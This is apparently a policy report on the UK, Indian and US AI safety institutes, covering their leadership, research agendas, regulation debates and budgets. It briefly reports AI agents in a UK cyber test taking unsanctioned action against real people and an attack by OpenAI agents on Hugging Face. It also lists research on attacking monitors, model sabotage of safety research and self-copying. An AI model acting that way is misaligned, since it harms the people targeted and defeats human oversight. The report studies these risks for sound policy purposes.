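It is less clear who leads the science. In June the institute advertised for two equal co-leaders: a director for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer for scientific direction. In *Chief Research Officer*, its advertisement for the second post, the institute asked for someone with a significant body of original research on frontier AI. UKTN's report on the August appointments names Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer but mentions no chief research officer. In November the institute called de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors". Burnikell was head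 of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran the institute's research teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, but his career has been in the civil service.

Some of the AI Security Institute's best-known scientists have left their posts. In March 2025, the institute's *AISI Team* listed Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield as the three research directors. By late November 2026, the institute described Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director.

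### Teams and priorities

The institute has staff for policy, operations and national security as well as research and engineering. It published its current research agenda in May 2025. The table shows its main research areas, based on the institute's descriptions, with an example of the work in each.

| Area | What researchers want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber misuse** | How much AI can help with cyber attacks | Ran models through simulated attacks with many steps |
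| **Chemistry and biology** | How much AI can help to develop weapons | Tested whether removing data before training makes open-weight biology models safer |
| **Safeguards** | How well protections prevent misuse | Built an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems |
| **Alignment** | Whether systems reliably behave as intended | Tested whether models would sabotage safety research |
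| **Control** | How to oversee a system that may not share its operators' aims | Attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally |
| **Autonomy** | Whether systems can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control | Built a test of the skills needed for self-copying |
| **Human influence** | How AI could change people's views or reduce their independence | Ran large experiments on persuasion |
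| **Societal resilience** | How society can withstand AI's spread through critical sectors | Set out a way to study risks in real-world use |

Much of this work, including that on alignment, control and autonomy, is about the risk of losing control of AI rather than the weapons and crime that the word "security" suggests.

The institute began by measuring what models can do, and in October 2026 it also began helping to say how companies should build them. That month it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. On the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised it a significant role in shaping technical standards. Burnham has since asked it to do more, and before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to 10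 Downing Street.

### Adviser to ministers

The director's job includes advising ministers and senior officials, sometimes at short notice, on what new AI systems mean for security and public policy. The chief research officer is meant to be one of the government's main sources of technical judgement. In principle, the institute supplies the evidence and elected politicians decide what to do about it. When the institute published its first survey of frontier AI trends in December 2025, the department stressed that the survey was "not intended to make policy recommendations" (DSIT, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

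The institute has sometimes had unusually direct access to the prime minister. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor. She reported directly to him and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

The response to the letter of 29 November 2026 shows how seriously the government can take the institute's advice. The letter warned Burnham that control might fall behind capability. It also said that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

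The letter was only partly responsible for this, as it gave scientific backing to a position that the government was already moving towards. Narayan had said seven weeks earlier that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency. In the week before Burnham spoke, services at the work and pensions ministry were forced offline by a cyber attack that he believed AI had assisted.

### Does voluntary cooperation work?

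Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change that. By October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

The case for the present arrangement is that companies will show a trusted research partner things they would hide from an inspector, and that good scientists would rather work in a laboratory than in an enforcement agency. Narayan defended part of this case in August, saying that Britain's access to frontier models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same. But he was willing to consider regulation if it became the better way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

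Supporters can point to the institute's good record on access. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to make public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It has also tested companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them. A company might hesitate to show those systems to an official who could fine it. Companies also benefit from the testing. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses), said that developers fix the problems he reports and tell him what they have done.

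This shows that goodwill can produce real access, but not that legal powers would destroy it. A company with a legal duty to disclose might disclose only the minimum and send its lawyers to every meeting. But this isn't inevitable, because bank supervisors have strong legal powers and still talk informally with the banks they oversee.

The argument about talent is weaker. The institute has hired well. Davies, an American, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted top technical people while paying less than the private sector. But its lack of legal powers seems to have little to do with that. On its recruitment page, the institute offers early access to models, ample computing power and the chance to publish. A regulator could offer all three, and could promise access more reliably if it had a statutory right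 to see models. The government also pays more for scarce skills. It advertised the chief research officer's post at £230,000 or more, while the range for the equally senior director's post was £100,000 to £162,500.

Critics say that cooperation with the institute can be withdrawn, as it was in September 2026. After a report that Anthropic had withheld a model, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and by 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

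The critics were therefore right about the weakness, but a British law would only partly fix it. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would work well against a reluctant company that wanted British customers, but much less well against a request from the US government, because the company could obey its own government and launch late in Britain.

### Is the institute a substitute for law?

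Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained about the delay, which it blamed on competing priorities rather than the institute.

Still, ministers do cite the institute when people ask them what protects the public. The Cabinet Office did so in September, in a reply, reported by LBC, about Anthropic's missing model. In November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass a cyber security bill, but the Downing Street account of his plans does not mention a law requiring developers to submit to testing. Supporters sometimes encourage confusion about the institute's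 powers. The headline of Mint's *AI oversight*, a September opinion article, calls it a "watchdog", which most people would take to mean a body with some power to intervene.

But the institute has also strengthened the case for legislation, because testing these models has made it much harder for the government to believe that voluntary promises are enough.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

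Those who want a law disagree about whether the institute should enforce it. The LabourList article argued that the institute should become the regulator because it already has the expertise. The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade prefers a new, separate regulator, according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules, if necessary by delaying or prohibiting a model's deployment.

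Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to depend less on early access to models and more on work that nobody can withhold from it, such as helping British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers and researching how to verify developers' claims. They admit that supporting an industry would go beyond the institute's remit and would need a political decision.

The committee's proposal for a regulator is the better of the two, mainly because the institute does dangerous work itself. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The committee wants the regulator to be able to pause high-risk testing, and if the institute held that power, it would have to decide when to use it on itself. Preserving trust is a weaker reason, because companies would soon realise that what they told the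 institute could reach the regulator, and some would become more guarded whichever office held the powers.

However, a separate regulator would need its own technical staff, or it would have to accept everything the institute told it without checking. If it hired its own staff, Britain would have two public bodies competing for the same few people, and the institute already has trouble keeping some of them.

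## How has India organised its work on AI safety?

India treats AI safety as a small part of a national programme to build an AI industry, and it pays universities and companies to do most of the research. India's institute still has no publicly known director or staff 22 months after the government announced it, while British politicians are debating what powers their institute should have. In the meantime, the Indian government has written national guidelines on AI, set up a group of ministers and officials to coordinate policy, and started to change its mind about whether India needs an AI law.

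### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau. IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, runs the mission. The corporation is a not-for-profit company that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up.

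The mission has seven pillars. Six aim to get more AI built and used in India, covering computing power, skills, money for start-ups, homegrown models, public datasets, and applications in fields such as farming and health care. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, addresses risk. It supports research projects, Indian-made tools, guidelines, and checklists developers can use to assess their own systems, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to parliament.

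The mission has moved fastest on computing power. Its first target was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models. By June 2026 it had more than 45,000, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a review of the past year by a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has 13 projects and an unfinished institute. Hiring chips from cloud companies is easier than founding a research institute, but the contrast still shows where most of the effort has gone.

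The government has said little about the institute. In December 2024, six weeks before the announcement, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of parliament), asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. Prasada's reply covered India's place in international AI rankings, the progress of all seven pillars and a list of 27 planned data laboratories. He answered neither of O'Brien's questions, and on the institute itself he mentioned only that year's consultation on its scope and operating model.

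### How the hub-and-spoke design works

IndiaAI announced the hub-and-spoke design in January 2025, but so far it has worked like an ordinary research grant programme.

IndiaAI sets the agenda by choosing themes and publishing calls for proposals. The first call included machine unlearning, bias, privacy, explainable AI and algorithm auditing. The second, which was open when Vaishnaw announced the institute, covered watermarks and labels for AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

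The second call was open only to Indian organisations, including universities, research institutes, start-ups and companies. IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals, and a committee drawn from several fields assessed them. IndiaAI announced the five winners in October 2025, more than eight months after launching the call (Press Information Bureau (2025)).

The winners do the work in their own laboratories. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur, for example, leads a deepfake detection project called Saakshya with its sister institute in Madras. Some projects include a government partner. The Telecommunication Engineering Center, the technical arm of the telecoms department, takes part in three of the eight projects from the first call.

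It is much less clear who receives the results. One project, ParakhAI, is an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms, so anyone will be able to use it. But officials have described no procedure that requires regulators to consider a project's findings, and companies do not have to test their products with the tools. A working institute could test the tools, choose the best and take them to regulators. For now, IndiaAI does the hub's job itself, alongside its work on chips, skills and start-ups.

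The design has advantages. India already has strong engineering institutes, and a grant lets their researchers work on safety without leaving their posts. The government doesn't have to outbid technology companies for staff, as Britain does. Research groups in different parts of the country are also more likely than one office in Delhi to notice that a system fails in a particular language.

India's scattered research teams, each with separate grants, are poorly suited to some tasks, such as testing unreleased models. A developer that shares such a model needs to know who will guard it, who has signed the confidentiality agreement and who can brief a minister that evening if the tests go wrong. Separate teams can't easily meet these needs. A properly staffed hub could, but India has not yet built one.

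### What exists in early December 2026?

Official statements have overstated how complete the institute is. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in February 2026 that India had created "a dedicated mechanism" for safe AI by launching the institute in January 2025, according to EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*. In March, the government's magazine, New India Samachar, described the institute as already at work.

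Two months later the government was still looking for someone to run the institute. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) advertised a single contract post in New Delhi, with applications due by 2 June. The director's first duty includes "finalisation of its scope of work", so sixteen months after announcing the institute, the government had not settled exactly what the institute would do. The director would also establish partnerships with universities, companies, civil society and ministries, and oversee model evaluations and red-teaming. The government therefore intends the institute to test AI systems as well as award research grants.

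| | Position in early December 2026, or at the latest date known |
|---|---|
| **Formal constitution** | Still ahead on 7 October; in November, Mint described efforts to make the institute operational |
| **Director** | Applications closed on 2 June; no public sign of an appointment |
| **Staff** | No published names or numbers |
| **Premises** | No known address; the director's post is in New Delhi |
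| **Partner institutions** | Universities, companies and other groups run projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar; no known agreement makes them members of the institute |
| **Publications** | None known under the institute's own name |
| **Model tests** | No known results |

It seems unlikely that an appointment went unreported, because the government publicises much smaller steps, including its calls for proposals. The mission deserves the credit for the 13 projects, since it chose the first eight before Vaishnaw announced the institute. Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said in October that the mission would add more projects once the institute formally existed.

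Ayush reported that Mayank Vatsa, an AI professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at about the same time that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems.) His criticism carries some weight because his institute holds at least two of the mission's projects. It may be slightly too harsh, since the health ministry launched a benchmarking platform for medical AI in February and others are working on benchmarks for Indian conditions. But as an opinion article in the Hindustan Times argued in October, a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution that can test models against it.

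### Why did the Guidelines avoid a general AI law?

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are the government's main statement of policy on AI. They rest on seven principles, called sutras: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Almost any government could endorse six of these, but "innovation over restraint" is a more distinct policy choice, since it means officials should lean towards innovation when caution would slow developers down.

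The government argued at the time that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough. Much of this argument is sound. Using a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account is already fraud, and India has laws on data protection, consumer rights and online platforms. Risks also differ between industries. A ministry official told the Hindustan Times in November 2026 that regulators could be stricter in critical sectors such as finance, but that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone" (Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). Several regulators, including those for banking, insurance and telecoms, have acted on their own.

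The argument is weaker for systems that belong to no single sector. A general-purpose model can write code for a bank and also give medical advice, but neither the central bank nor the health ministry is responsible for the model itself. Critics also said that the approach left gaps on autonomous agents and on who is accountable when AI causes harm. According to Lokmat Times, Prasada assured parliament in December 2025 that the Guidelines did not allow companies to deploy high-risk AI without restriction. But the Guidelines are voluntary, so only existing laws could stop a company from doing so, and only in the cases they cover.

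Ministers and officials moved towards regulating AI during 2026. In July the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, noted that the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, was now restricting access to some frontier models. He wanted guardrails that AI platforms would have to follow but that wouldn't stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). In October Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as proof of a "dire need" for regulation. By 23 October Vaishnaw was saying that AI's risks now justified a law, as reported in EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

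The Guidelines remain in place despite this, and officials still want industry to do much of the work and sector regulators to keep their role. But the Guidelines were written on the expectation that India would not need a general AI law, and within a year the minister responsible for them had decided that it did need one.

### The governance group and its experts

The Guidelines proposed three bodies: an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and the safety institute for research and testing. The government set up the group and the committee in April 2026.

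By then the group was called the AI Governance and Economic Group. The government said it was also acting on its annual Economic Survey, which had called for a body to align the spread of AI with the needs of workers, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. Vaishnaw chairs the group and Prasada is his deputy. Other members include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, the chief executive of its policy think tank NITI Aayog, and the top civil servants of several departments.

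Much of the group's work is economic. It must forecast AI's effects on employment, plan AI's deployment over the next ten years, and sort possible uses into those that India should deploy, pilot or defer, based on whether data, skills and laws are ready and whether the labour market can adjust. The group must also study emerging risks, find gaps in the law and hold companies to existing rules. The same committee could therefore delay a use of AI either to protect jobs or to prevent an accident, which makes sense in a country with so many informal workers. But the group may spend its time on jobs, where voters feel the effects, and leave rarer risks for later.

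Krishnan's ministry leads the expert committee. According to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*, the committee includes B. Ravindran of IIT Madras, Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of three industry bodies. The report names nobody from a civil society group, although such groups took part in the 2024 consultation on the institute. The committee's duties include assessing what new AI systems can do. In Britain, a large technical staff does this work. An expert committee that meets from time to time can't run its own evaluations, though it can read other people's.

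There is no public evidence that either body has met. Mint's review of the Guidelines' first year lists many measures by ministries and regulators, but mentions the group and the committee only to record that MeitY set them up. They may have met privately, since Indian officials don't routinely publish minutes of such meetings. In April, Business Standard reported plans for a legal framework that would set clear limits for AI products and include sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision. This suggests that some officials were considering legislation six months before Vaishnaw publicly announced the change, but it does not show that the group decided anything.

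### What are India's priorities?

IndiaAI says that the institute's research will use Indian data and reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Modi said that India's emerging framework for assessing AI risks covers national security, deepfakes that target women, and dangers to children and the elderly.

These priorities call for tests that foreign developers may not think to run. An American bias test will probably check whether a hiring system treats black and white applicants alike, but it is unlikely to check whether the system infers an applicant's caste from her surname or marks her down for coming from a poor state. Some of the mission's projects deal with bias, including one at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur on health care systems. A medical AI system trained mainly on data from patients at private hospitals in big cities could give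 poor advice in a village clinic, even though nobody designed it to discriminate.

Access is the other main priority. Vaishnaw presented the mission in January 2025 as a way to bring technology to people at the bottom of the economic pyramid. The government has since approved 543 data and AI laboratories in smaller cities, and in August 2026 Modi set a target of training one crore (ten million) young people in AI skills within a year. Ministers see the lack of access as a harm in itself, for example to a farmer whose language no chatbot understands. Access and safety can conflict, because a system that quickly reaches ten million new users also exposes them to its mistakes, and many of them will have little experience of spotting a fake.

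### Do these priorities leave frontier risks uncovered?

Supporters of the Indian approach argue that copying someone else's system would fail. Industry experts told the news site Rediff in October that India needed a different framework from those of the United States and the European Union to deal with threats such as deepfakes and cyber attacks (Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026)). Division of labour is another good argument for the approach. Britain has spent years learning how to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and it publishes much of what it finds. Money that India spends repeating those tests may do less good than money spent on detecting fake videos in Tamil, which few people outside India are likely to fund.

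But none of the mission's announced research themes covers biological or chemical weapons or the loss of control over AI, though the stress-testing work could touch on them. Other Indian bodies deal with part of the problem. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, released a blueprint on AI-assisted cyber threats in May 2026 and guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems in November. These help organisations defend themselves, but they don't help the government work out what the next frontier model will be able to do, including things that don't require an Indian language, such as breaking into an Indian bank.

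India can't be sure of learning this from others either. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and the British institute temporarily lost access to some models in September. The Hindustan Times article argued that India's armed forces also need a trusted tester, because nobody should rely on the seller alone to vet a system that may one day inform decisions about the use of force. It also warned that other countries are already writing international rules for AI, so India risks having to accept standards it did not help write.

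Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AISC, a Paris-based advocacy body, suggested that India could become a centre for testing frontier models, much as it became a maker of generic medicines (Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*). His colleague Cyrus Hodes put the potential market for Indian safety tools at $300 billion, a figure that deserves caution because it comes from an advocate and depends on a forecast for the whole industry. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, whereas a manufacturer can copy a drug once its patent has expired.

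The two sets of risks overlap more than either side usually admits. A model trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon in English may still comply when asked in Marathi or Bengali. India has many people who know these languages and could test for such failures, but it would have to negotiate the access to models that testing requires. Testing safeguards in Indian languages is probably the most useful thing the institute could do first, because it would serve the country's own priorities and give foreign developers a reason to cooperate.

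The government may soon need the institute more than it expected. On 16 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said that officials were considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, and that a consultation paper could appear in December. If India requires tests before launch, it could let developers run them or accept results from the UK or the US. To check the results independently, the institute would need a director, technical staff and secure computers, and hiring would have to start well before the requirements took effect.

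## How much does each government spend, and what does the money buy?

In 2026 Britain is spending about $80 million a year on its institute. The American centre gets $10 million a year in regular funding, and India has set aside less than half a million dollars a year for the safety pillar of its AI mission. These gaps would remain at any plausible exchange rate, but the three budgets don't cover the same things.

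### Does the American centre have $10 million or $15 million?

Congress provides the US centre for AI safety with $10 million a year, the figure the Associated Press gave on 8 November in a report that also appeared as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Both figures have been correct, because the higher one includes $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The fund lent the centre $10 million, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years.

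The American fiscal year ends on 30 September, so $15 million was right until then and $10 million is the better figure for December. That may still be slightly too high, because Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for 2026.

NIST also has a separate $45 million for AI research, which is not part of the centre's budget. Adding the two together would make the centre's budget look more than five times as large as it is. Other parts of NIST have their own AI programmes. The Information Technology Laboratory, for example, runs evaluations of generated text, images, video and code, and helps organisations assess the effects of AI systems they have deployed, according to NIST (2026).

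The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's funding to $27 million: a base of $11 million, plus $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. Congress decides whether to grant the request. More than five weeks after the fiscal year began on 1 October, the Associated Press still gave the allocation as $10 million, so the increase had apparently not taken effect.

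Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, said in January 2026 that it probably needed close to $100 million a year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

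IFP has published the most detailed estimate, which sets out two possible budgets for the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary gave the centre. With $26 million a year, the centre could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would leave many secondary tasks undone. Doing everything asked of it would cost $84 million. The largest item in that budget is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and another $13.7 million would go on running the evaluations and monitoring the field. Computing would cost between $5 million and $6 million, or 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads.

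The think tank is campaigning for a bigger centre and checked its staffing estimates against the British institute's, which helps explain why its total is close to the British budget. But the administration itself requested $27 million, almost the same as the think tank's cheaper version, which suggests that officials broadly accept that the present budget is too small.

Commerce officials could also find money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and managers can move roughly 70 per cent of it. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that movable money. Other NIST programmes would have to shrink, and their supporters would object. The centre's budget is therefore small partly because of choices made inside the Commerce Department.

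### Britain's settlement and the extra £120 million

The British institute's basic budget is set through the financial year 2029/30. It was £66 million in 2025/26 and is £60 million a year for the four years after that, which adds up to £240 million, according to DSIT (2025). The government had already announced the £240 million in June 2025, as part of the settlement that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes.

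The plan describes this money as enough "to maintain current operations", but £60 million is 9 per cent less than £66 million. At 2 per cent inflation, the £60 million due in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years.

The new government has since added £120 million to the settlement for testing, research and the development of technical standards. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced the money on 24 October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later. The announcement does not give a period for this money, although it does for the £23 million going to another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. The period matters because £40 million a year for three years would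 be a large and lasting expansion, while a single payment could pay for equipment or a short burst of research but would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

The £120 million was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies, as reported by Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. The wider package includes several sums that are outside the institute's budget:

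- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats.
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence.
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI agents operating outside their intended controls.

The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the institute examines. The credits don't go to the institute itself and may be very useful to the laboratory's scientists, but they make the government more dependent on two companies it may later want to regulate.

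### India's mission and its small safety pillar

In the government's breakdown of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, Safe and Trusted AI gets ₹20.46 crore over five years, an average of ₹4.09 crore a year. That is 0.2 per cent of the mission's total of ₹10,371.92 crore, the figure most often quoted for India. Computing power gets ₹4,563 crore, more than 200 times as much as safety.

The cabinet approved these amounts in March 2024, almost eleven months before Vaishnaw announced the safety institute. The ₹20.46 crore was therefore meant for research projects, tools and guidelines, and probably did not cover a new institute's director, technical staff and secure computers. No separate budget for the institute is known, nor is any public figure for how much the mission has spent on the safety pillar. That spending could be lower than the approved outlay, which is only permission to spend.

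### Budgets, staff and computers side by side

The table gives the latest official figure for each country where one is known. The Indian column covers the Safe and Trusted AI pillar because the institute has no known budget of its own.

| | US centre | UK institute | India's safety pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual budget** | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 (congressional appropriation), plus about $5 million from a federal loan that ended with that year | £60 million in 2026/27 (DSIT), plus a share of £120 million over an unstated period (HM Treasury) | ₹4.09 crore, the average of ₹20.46 crore over five years (IndiaAI Mission budget, 2024) |
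| **Staff** | No official total known | About 200, more than 100 of them technical, in June 2026 (AI Security Institute) | None known at the institute |
| **Computing resources** | No official figure known | Priority access to the national AI Research Resource, promised in 2023 (UK government) | No known reserved share of the mission's 45,000 or so GPUs |
| **Research grants** | No large programme known; works mainly through unpaid partnerships | Alignment Project, £15 million at its launch in July 2025, and smaller schemes (UK government) | 13 projects chosen in 2024 and 2025 (IndiaAI) |

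The American centre's staff total is missing, but its funding allows a rough estimate. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if the centre spent nothing on computers, contracts or travel. The British institute's core budget works out at £300,000 for each of its roughly 200 staff, including non-staff costs. A centre funded at the same rate would have about 25 employees. The American centre may also have borrowed staff from other agencies, but both estimates suggest a few dozen people at most.

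It is hard to put an annual figure on the British institute's computing because the institute shares its computing resources with the country's other researchers. DSIT launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, and the June 2025 settlement included a twentyfold expansion of that resource. This money is separate from the institute's £240 million, which therefore leaves out part of the institute's computing costs.

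### Is the American budget really one-eighth of the British one?

The Associated Press wrote that the American centre has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. To test this, the table converts all three sums to dollars. It uses a rate of $1.34 to the pound, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. The rupee rate, ₹90 to the dollar, is a round assumption, but a rate 10 per cent higher or lower would change the small Indian sum by only about $50,000.

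| | Annual sum | In dollars | Compared with the US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US centre** | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| **UK institute** | £60 million | $80.5 million | 8 times as much |
| **India's safety pillar** | ₹4.09 crore | $0.45 million | One twenty-second as much |

The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth is right for the core budgets, since $10 million is 12.4% of $80.5 million. It would have been slightly too high for the previous British financial year, when the budget was £66 million, or $88.6 million at the same exchange rate, and $10 million was about one-ninth of that. The British budget is between five and six times the $15 million that the American centre had until September.

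The American centre's budget is one-eighth of the British institute's, but the new British money will probably lower that fraction. If the institute spends the £120 million evenly over three years, its annual budget will rise to £100 million ($134 million), and the American centre will have about one-thirteenth as much. If Congress grants the requested $27 million, the American centre would have a fifth as much.

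Britain spends about 177 times as much on its institute as India budgets for its safety pillar. But India does have money for AI, since its mission as a whole averages about $230 million a year at the same exchange rate, almost three times the British institute's core budget. A tenth of that yearly amount would fund an institute at more than twice the American centre's regular funding.

These comparisons don't adjust for the size of each government. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of total government spending as Britain does. That looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending is roughly $7 trillion, so Britain's £60 million corresponds to a little over $300 million. IFP may have used a narrower definition of the British budget. On either estimate, the US spends far less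 than one-eighth of what Britain does as a share of government spending.

### What the comparison leaves out

The largest omission is American AI safety work done outside the centre. In March 2026 the centre chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the energy and homeland security departments. Their experts help test models for dangerous abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology. If an Energy Department weapons scientist spends a month designing questions for a model, the centre's $10 million does not include her salary for that work.

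The June executive order widened this gap by giving the classified cyber tests to other agencies. Their spending on the tests is unknown, and the NSA's whole budget is secret, so total American spending could be several times the centre's budget.

Britain has the same kind of hidden spending on a smaller scale. The National Cyber Security Centre uses its own staff and money to work on AI threats, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory contributes too.

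Indian universities bear much of the cost of safety research, because a professor who wins a grant usually already has a salary and a laboratory. Money also buys more in India, where wages and prices are lower. On the generous assumption that a dollar buys four times as much research there as in the United States, the safety pillar's $0.45 million a year would be worth about $1.8 million, which is still less than a fifth of the American centre's regular budget. This adjustment does not apply to advanced chips, which India imports at world prices.

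### What British grants have paid for

Most of the British institute's money pays for its own staff and their tests, but some goes to outside researchers. Its best-known scheme is the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon also offered cloud computing credits.

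The fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. By then it had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Such partners let Britain support more research than its own budget would allow, but companies are helping to pay for research into their own products' faults. This need not bias the results if independent scientists choose the projects and publish whatever they find, though a company might be less eager to renew its contribution after an embarrassing paper.

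The projects are too new to judge by their findings. Alignment research is also harder to assess than a test of a finished model. A team that tries and fails to prove that a training method prevents deception may still have saved others from relying on that method.

The institute has also run smaller schemes. In May 2024 it announced an £8.5 million programme for research on protecting society from AI's effects, and in 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for work on safeguards, control, alignment and resilience. For comparison, a £1 million grant from the Alignment Project is worth about ₹12 crore, more than half of what India budgeted for its entire safety pillar over five years.

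### India's 13 projects

IndiaAI chose eight projects from its first call in 2024 and five from its second in 2025. If these 13 projects shared the pillar's ₹20.46 crore equally, each would receive about ₹1.6 crore, or $175,000. The average grant must be smaller if that money also pays for guidelines, events or administration.

Tech Observer's *IndiaAI selects five AI projects for deepfake detection, bias mitigation* lists the institutions in the second group. In the table, NIT stands for National Institute of Technology and TEC for the Telecommunication Engineering Center. The IIITs are separate institutes that specialise in information technology.

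| Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|
| **First call (2024)** | |
| IIT Jodhpur | Remove the influence of chosen data from generative models |
| IIT Roorkee | Generate artificial data to reduce bias in datasets |
| NIT Raipur | Reduce bias in health care systems |
| Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune, and Mindgraph Technology | Make AI used for security explainable and protective of privacy |
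| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Train models without exposing private data |
| IIIT Delhi and TEC | Build tools for assessing whether a model is fair |
| CivicDataLab | Build ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Build Track-LLM, a tool for testing the risks and transparency of language models |
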